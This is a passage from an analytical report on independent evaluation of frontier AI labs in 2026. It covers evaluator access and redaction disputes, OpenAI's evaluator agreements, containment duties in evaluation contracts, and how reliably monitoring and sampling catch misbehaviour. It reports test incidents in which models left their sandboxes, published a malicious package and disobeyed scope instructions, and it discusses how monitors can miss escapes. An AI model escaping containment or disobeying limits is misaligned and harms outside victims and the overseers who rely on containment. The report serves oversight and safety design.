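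METR criticised Anthropic despite the redactions. It published a second report that day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR had read the public risk report, a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

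This finding is a strong argument for deep access. An evaluator who had read only the public report would have struggled to discover that it understated something. The finding also bears out METR's complaint in May that Anthropic was neglecting the period before full automation.

McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off, said he thought Anthropic had made the right choice, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

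The roadmap argument is plausible, since a description of which methods work would help anyone trying to copy them. But the commercial and safety reasons support the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. This gave it an unusually large financial interest in what the report revealed, though it doesn't show that the company removed anything for the wrong reason.

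METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to explain how much its findings depended on that material. Readers of the November reports therefore know that important evidence is missing, while readers of the OpenAI summary can't tell whether any is.

It isn't clear that the third tier would have led to a fuller report. Figures on the pace of research are neither customer data nor legal advice, and only some of them would reveal a model's architecture. If those three subjects are the main grounds for redaction, Anthropic would have had to leave in much more of the evidence. If information that could help competitors can also be redacted, the report might have been much the same.

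### OpenAI's agreements in November

After Amodei's September proposal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same kind of access. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. In the first stage, it will have access to selected models and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training), relevant training data, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them.

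Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or grudge. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, and there is no log to confirm it. OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to attest, and readers would learn only that unspecified testimony was missing.

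The other three agreements are narrower:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as intended. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations also plan a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.
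- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them.

Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. It does seem closer to engineering help than to inspection, so counting Goodfire among OpenAI's outside evaluators could overstate how many outsiders are checking the company.

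He welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements were short, evaluators could not read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limited whom they could talk to. None of the four would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety practices and commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar criticisms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise. The published terms support the complaint about access, though former employees may have their own grievances.

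The main arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | The developer's power over the report | What they could disclose about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some staff | Redaction, and only a broad public summary | Nothing independently |
| METR's review for Anthropic, October | One internal report | Veto and redaction, neither used | That there were none |
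| METR's assessment of Anthropic, August to October | Training data, unreleased results, staff interviews | Redaction of anything non-public | That they occurred and how much they mattered |
| METR in Anthropic's third tier, from October | Roughly what risk staff see | Narrow redactions, no veto | That they occurred and whether METR objects |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, data, monitoring systems and researchers | Redaction of confidential material, control over staff testimony | How they affect its conclusions |

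### Secrets, interviews and small teams

The developers' case for control rests mainly on trade secrets. Companies fear that evaluators who work inside them could carry valuable information to competitors, and the information that reveals a risk is often what a competitor would want. For example, knowing how efficiently a new method trains a model helps predict how soon a dangerous ability will arrive, but a rival could also use that figure to judge that the method is worth copying.

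METR's experience gives this fear some support. In August 2026 it disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that works for several developers would be an attractive target, because one break-in could expose all of them. That risk is a reason to keep the evidence on the developer's computers, as OpenAI did in the summer pilot, but it doesn't justify control over the evaluator's conclusions.

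METR set out its own requests on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because an employee may not admit to a problem in front of a manager who decides promotions. The engineers who acted for the FAA inside Boeing faced a similar difficulty.

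Reviews need to be timely because developers replace their models quickly. METR's November verdict on the early-warning threshold covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, almost four months earlier. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, its newest ones were probably much more capable by then. A review published after a training run has finished can still correct the record, but it can't inform the decision whether to continue that run.

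Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also criticized the size of the teams. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience of the process. He expected six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with an employee's volume of documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more enthusiastic, and said companies rarely give outsiders such access voluntarily.

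Even a small team can use random samples to look for widespread habits, such as staff closing safety alerts without reading them, though Krell is right that METR can't audit everything. The company may also find problems while preparing for an inspection. For example, gathering records for METR led Anthropic to the fourth break-in.

A review team of six is more of a problem when no other team is doing the same work. METR carried out or shared in most of the reviews described here, and it works with several of the largest developers. If METR has a blind spot, such as looking for dramatic sabotage and overlooking ordinary failures of access control, its reviews of different companies will all share it. OpenAI's choice of four organisations reduces this risk a little, although each will check something different.

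### The White House Accord and levels of assurance

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. UA.News describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that the Accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

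OpenAI presented its November agreements as part of complying with the Accord. Punto Informatico linked METR's much wider access at Anthropic to Anthropic's signing of the Accord. If both are right, a developer can satisfy the Accord by letting six people read most of what its risk staff read, or by giving outsiders a few weeks with selected material. Readers who know only that a company says it complies therefore know little about what the evaluator saw or was free to publish.

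Graded levels of assurance could make such statements more informative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. These levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, whereas Anthropic's tiers describe what Anthropic allows an evaluator to do. An evaluator with a third-tier laptop could still provide little assurance if it had only a week to use it.

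A published level would let an insurer or a regulator see at a glance that the October review of a single document and the 11 weeks inside Anthropic were different kinds of work, although both carry METR's name. But companies might advertise the level and leave out the scope, and even a very thorough audit could cover only one training run.

The highest level would also demand much more than the 2026 arrangements provided. Evaluators mostly worked with material the developer had selected or agreed to show, and they relied on the developer's staff to explain it. That can work well with a company that wants to find its own mistakes. To detect a company hiding something, an evaluator would need to pull records that nobody had prepared for it, compare them with evidence from outside the company, and publish what it found without asking permission.

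## Writing the agreement for a delegated AI evaluation

A developer and an outside evaluator settle access and publication rights in an agreement. If the evaluator will run a model with its safeguards off, the agreement also has to specify who keeps the model contained. None of the public accounts of Irregular's tests names a person whose job was to check the internet connection or read the network logs.

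Irregular's description of its repairs was just as vague. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward complained that the description gave no dates, no named owners for the corrective measures, and no criteria outsiders could use to verify them. An agreement can set these out before anything goes wrong. For each duty, it should name one responsible party, the evidence that party must produce, and someone on the other side to check it.

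### What Anthropic asks of its test partners

A useful starting point is the set of practices in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. The company asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them:

- Verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated. By default, its only outside connection should be to the interface through which the test software reaches the model. The partner should also have the model itself try to escape, under close human supervision and with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
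- Confirm that each task is solvable.
- State in every prompt what is in and out of scope, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims ("You do not have internet access").
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, with a monitor that knows the scope, alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes beyond it.

The second practice matters because a model that can't complete a task often tries another way, as happened in two of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. A task that was solvable last month may have a broken server today, so shortly before the runs begin, the partner should check that each task can still be completed.

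Phrasing limits as instructions helps because an instruction applies however the network is configured. A claim about the network can turn out to be false, as it did in July. But a model can disobey an instruction, as Mythos 5 did at the UK AI Security Institute.

Anthropic relies mostly on the evaluator's own reports about isolation and solvability. The evaluator runs both checks on its own machines, and the published practices don't require it to send Anthropic proof or let Anthropic repeat them. Anthropic can check the wording of the limits, because the prompts that state them have to reach its model. It can also see the model's reasoning and the actions the model requests. But it can't tell from its own servers whether the evaluator's monitor is running or what other traffic has left the evaluator's network, so it relies on the evaluator for much of the monitoring too.

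Self-reporting can fail even when everyone is honest. Before July, Irregular could have told Anthropic in good faith that its environment was sealed.

### Seven duties

The table below lists suggested terms for a test that runs in the evaluator's environment. If the developer hosts the test, the two sides should swap roles for isolation, monitoring, stopping and logs. The developer's environments also need checking, because Anthropic found various misconfigurations in its internal environments, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

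| Duty | Responsible party | Evidence it must leave | Who checks the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Evaluator's test lead | Targets, permitted actions and exact prompt, dated before the first run | Developer reads and signs them |
| Network isolation | Evaluator's infrastructure lead | Log of failed attempts to reach outside addresses before each evaluation | Developer repeats the attempts from inside the environment |
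| Live monitoring | Evaluator's monitoring lead | Every alert, with a reason for each one dismissed | Developer plants a harmless violation and looks for the alert |
| Stopping a run | Evaluator's shift lead | Time of the alert and time the model lost access | Developer compares these with its own server records |
| Waivers | Developer's safety lead, who doesn't answer for the release date | Signed decision with a reason, a substitute check and an expiry date | Evaluator refuses to start without it |
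| Keeping logs | Evaluator's records lead | Prompts, outputs, network traffic and settings for every run | Developer asks for a few old runs at random |
| Notice to third parties | Evaluator's incident lead | Copy of each notice and the time it went out | Developer confirms that the victim received it |

OpenAI announced on 4 August that it would review a similar list of terms for outside tests. Its list also included the handling of credentials. The agreement should cover this because a model that breaks into a real system may obtain working passwords.

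The scope needs fictional names that can't lead to anything real. Irregular plans to recheck its names before each run, because people keep registering new web addresses. According to The Record, Woodward pointed out that this helps only if the real address appeared after Irregular designed the test. The LessWrong post *Your evaluation's fake names should be unclaimable* argues for names that nobody can register.

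The malicious package on PyPI supports that argument. A document in the simulation included instructions for new developers to install a package that didn't exist, so the model registered the name and published its own. The name would have passed a recheck because it had no real owner, which is also what made the attack possible. For web addresses, designers can use endings such as ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing. For software packages, they would probably need a private copy of the registry inside the test network.

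To check isolation, the evaluator should try to connect to the outside, not just read the settings. Three US agencies went further in ten voluntary practices published on 16 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies recommend a strict list of permitted addresses, with any necessary traffic going through a monitored gateway. They also suggest canaries, which are decoys that reveal when a model has reached somewhere it shouldn't be.

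Monitoring records should include dismissed alerts because people can get used to ignoring alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

If both companies may stop a run but neither must, each can wait for the other. The agreement should therefore require the evaluator's shift lead to stop it and let the developer cut off the model as a backup. The monitor should end the run automatically, without waiting for someone to read the alert. For its own unreleased models, OpenAI aims to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). That is useful for investigating an incident but slow for preventing one, since real systems downloaded the malicious PyPI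 package within about an hour. The US practices also call for a policy on shutting down when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Without such a policy, staff could mistake a broken monitor's lack of alerts for a test without incidents.

The most important waiver to control is the one that allows internet access. When a test needs it, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. This is a sensible substitute check, but the published practices don't specify who decides. The US agencies want senior leaders to be satisfied with the level of risk before an evaluation starts or resumes. A senior leader may also be the person most eager to release the model, so the table gives the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the release.

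Logs need to last longer than it takes to discover a fault. Anthropic didn't find the January 2026 break-in until August, so a six-month limit might have destroyed the evidence. A two-year limit would be safer. The evaluator should also keep a copy of the environment, and the developer a copy of the model, because investigators may want to re-run the test with small changes. Irregular also recommends agreeing in advance how to share transcripts and other forensic evidence, which would save the two companies from negotiating over confidentiality while a victim waits.

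It seems better for the evaluator to notify victims, even though the developer is the duty holder for its model. When several customers' models attack the same website, only the evaluator can give one complete account. The agreement would have to lift any confidentiality rule that prevents this. It should also set a deadline for the notice, perhaps 24 hours after either side confirms a break-in, and have the developer send it if the evaluator misses the deadline.

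### Tracing old runs to a faulty set-up

Suppose the evaluator discovers in July that one version of its test software had an open internet connection. A developer that hired the evaluator in April will want to know whether its own runs used that version. A commentary in SC Media argues that AI testing contracts rarely address this question because they cover the individual job and not the equipment used for it. The commentary proposes three contract terms.

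The first is a dated record of every run. It would list the version of the environment, the network policy in effect, the targets, the model and its safeguards, whether the run shared equipment with other customers, and where the evidence is stored. A promise that "the environment is isolated" can't replace this record, which is needed in case the promise turns out to be wrong.

The entry on network access should come from a measurement. If the evaluator copies "no internet access" from its settings file into 10,000 records, and the settings didn't work, all of them will be false. An entry such as "tried five outside addresses at 09:14, all failed" is harder to get wrong by accident. It is also harder to alter later if the developer receives a copy the same day.

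This record has a different purpose from the disclosures companies recommend for published results. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says an assessment should disclose the system tested, its tools and test software, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. These details help a reader judge whether a score is meaningful, but they would not be enough to find the runs that went through a faulty version in the second week of April.

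The second term would require the evaluator to report a serious defect even if it was found during another customer's test. To avoid too many reports of minor bugs, SC Media limits the duty to material defects in equipment used in the customer's own runs. The notice would list the affected runs and dates, the control that failed, any outside network activity, and any evidence the evaluator hadn't yet examined. It wouldn't need to name the other customer.

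Irregular warned OpenAI quickly, but it hasn't published whether a contract required this. A small company with less influence might have waited longer.

The third term gives the customer the right to have past runs traced, which means the evaluator compares them with the faulty version and reports the result. Tracing can be slow without good records, because logs expire and the people who ran a test may not be the ones who maintain the software. SC Media expects the right to be useful even if nobody exercises it, because an evaluator that may have to trace its runs has a reason to label them properly from the start.

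Suppose a developer bought 8,000 runs in spring and, according to the records, 1,200 of them used the faulty version. Its staff can search those 1,200 first. They can also decide whether to repeat those runs, because internet access may have changed the scores as well as put outsiders at risk.

These terms still rely heavily on the evaluator, which writes the record, decides whether a defect is material and does the tracing. The developer can test the system before an emergency by choosing an old run from its own server records and asking the evaluator for the matching entry.

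### How much would sampling have caught?

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It didn't publish the sample size. The figures from its first review show how much the sample size would have mattered.

That review covered 141,006 runs and found six bad ones. Suppose a reviewer had examined each run with a probability of 10%. The chance of missing all six is 0.9 multiplied by itself six times, so the chance of seeing at least one is

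1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 47%

Seeing one bad run wouldn't have revealed the full extent of the problem. The six runs belonged to three incidents, with four runs in one and a single run in each of the others. To learn of all three, the reviewer would have needed at least one of the four and both of the single runs:

(1 − 0.9^4) × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.3%

| Share of runs reviewed | Runs to read | Chance of seeing at least one bad run | Chance of seeing all three incidents |
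|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1,400 | 6% | Less than 0.001% |
| 10% | About 14,100 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 50% | About 70,500 | 98% | 23% |

A reviewer would have to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run. The back-check formula gives about 70,000 because it allows for reading the same run twice, which makes a difference when the sample is such a large share of the total. For a 95% chance of seeing all three incidents, the reviewer would have to read more than 97% of the runs.

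These figures assume that every run has the same chance of review, independently of the others, and that a reviewer always recognises a bad run, which is optimistic. If reviewers recognise only 80% of bad runs, the chance of seeing at least one in a 10% sample falls from 47% to 39%. The figures also assume only six bad runs, but the first review had overlooked the set of runs that contained a seventh.

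A reviewer could do better by sampling some runs more heavily than others. All six bad runs involved Irregular's environments, so a reviewer who had concentrated on outside firms would have been more likely to find one. Looking for any contact with the internet, not just attacks, would also help. If 200 runs had made some outside connection, most of them harmless, even a 1% sample would have had about an 87% chance of including at least one.

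An automatic alert on any outside connection covers every run, regardless of how many transcripts people read. If the alert worked 90% of the time, independently each time, it would have had an 81% chance of flagging all three incidents, compared with 0.3% for the 10% sample. It could also have alerted people at the first connection, before the model attacked anyone, whereas a later review can only find harm after it has happened.

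The alert's failures probably wouldn't be independent. An alert that is installed wrongly might miss every connection, much as one faulty setting at Anthropic switched off a filter for eleven months. Before each evaluation, the evaluator should deliberately make an outside connection and confirm that the alert goes off. An alert can also miss traffic that resembles a permitted connection. In the Hugging Face attack, the models got out through a flaw in a proxy for software packages, which was an approved part of the set-up. If a test allows internet access, a simple alert will go off constantly, so the monitor has to distinguish permitted connections from others.

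Sampling is still worthwhile, because it can turn up problems that nobody wrote an alert for, such as a model misusing a permitted tool. But a developer shouldn't rely on a 10% sample to detect events this rare.

### Delay

Adding safeguards after an incident can take months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) detected its incident on 28 July and then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most evaluation work only around the start of October, after several teams had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered test design. Developers continued to release models during those two months.

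Safeguards take less time away from testing if they are ready beforehand. A script can try to reach a few outside addresses in minutes. Having a model attempt to escape takes longer, and Anthropic wants partners to do this at length before they begin. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours for a whole set of tests, so half a day of checks would take a sixth to a quarter of that time. If the developer won't move the release date, the evaluator will have to run fewer tests or skip some checks. The agreement should therefore count the evaluator's time from when the environment passes its checks, not from when the developer delivers the model.

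### Less realistic tests

Sealing a test also makes it less realistic, which is Irregular's main objection. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Insurance Journal that a test should get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Evaluators already struggle with this. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure results mean much outside the test's settings.

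One compromise is to cut most runs off from the internet and allow access only in a small number that people watch live. This takes a lot of skilled labor. If each run takes 20 hours, watching 50 of them takes 1,000 hours, and the watchers must understand hacking well enough to notice when an attack leaves the simulation. For many tests, a copy of the websites and tools the model needs would probably be good enough.

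Ending runs early also affects the results. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 tasks and fails 70, and the monitor stops the other 10. If the evaluator counts the stopped runs as failures, it will report a 20% success rate, although the model might have solved up to 30%. The evaluator should report stopped runs separately, particularly since a model that gets out of the environment may be one of the more capable ones.

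### Developer control and independence

The terms in the table give the developer a lot of influence, because it approves the scope, inspects the evaluator's systems, reads old logs and can cut off the model. According to NPR, evaluators already have less power than the companies they assess and face possible conflicts of interest. A developer could use containment as an excuse to stop a test that was going badly.

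Developers also control whether a test happens. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* links to a report that Anthropic withheld its model Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release, the first time it had excluded the institute. If a government body can lose access, a small evaluator is in a weak position to reject a developer's terms.

The agreement can limit this power. The developer should be able to stop a run only to contain it, and must give a written reason within a day. The evaluator should be free to publish how many runs the developer stopped and why. The developer should approve the safety limits in the scope but not choose which abilities the evaluator tests. It should also promise not to train its models on the test questions. Because its servers run the model, the developer will see many of the results as they happen, so the evaluator can't rely on secrecy.

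The agreement could also have the developer pay for containment separately, at a price that doesn't depend on the findings. An evaluator on a fixed fee that has to pay for monitors, log storage and escape tests will have less left for the evaluation itself. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the evaluator Apollo Research, warns that outside evaluations inside AI companies may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence.

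A separate firm could also inspect the containment. The US agencies recommend that organisations work with independent auditors to assess their controls, monitoring and detection. Such an auditor could test the network and read the alerts without seeing the model's scores, so the developer would have fewer reasons to supervise the evaluator directly. Hiring one would also add a contract and give another party access to an unreleased model, so it makes most sense for the highest-risk tests.
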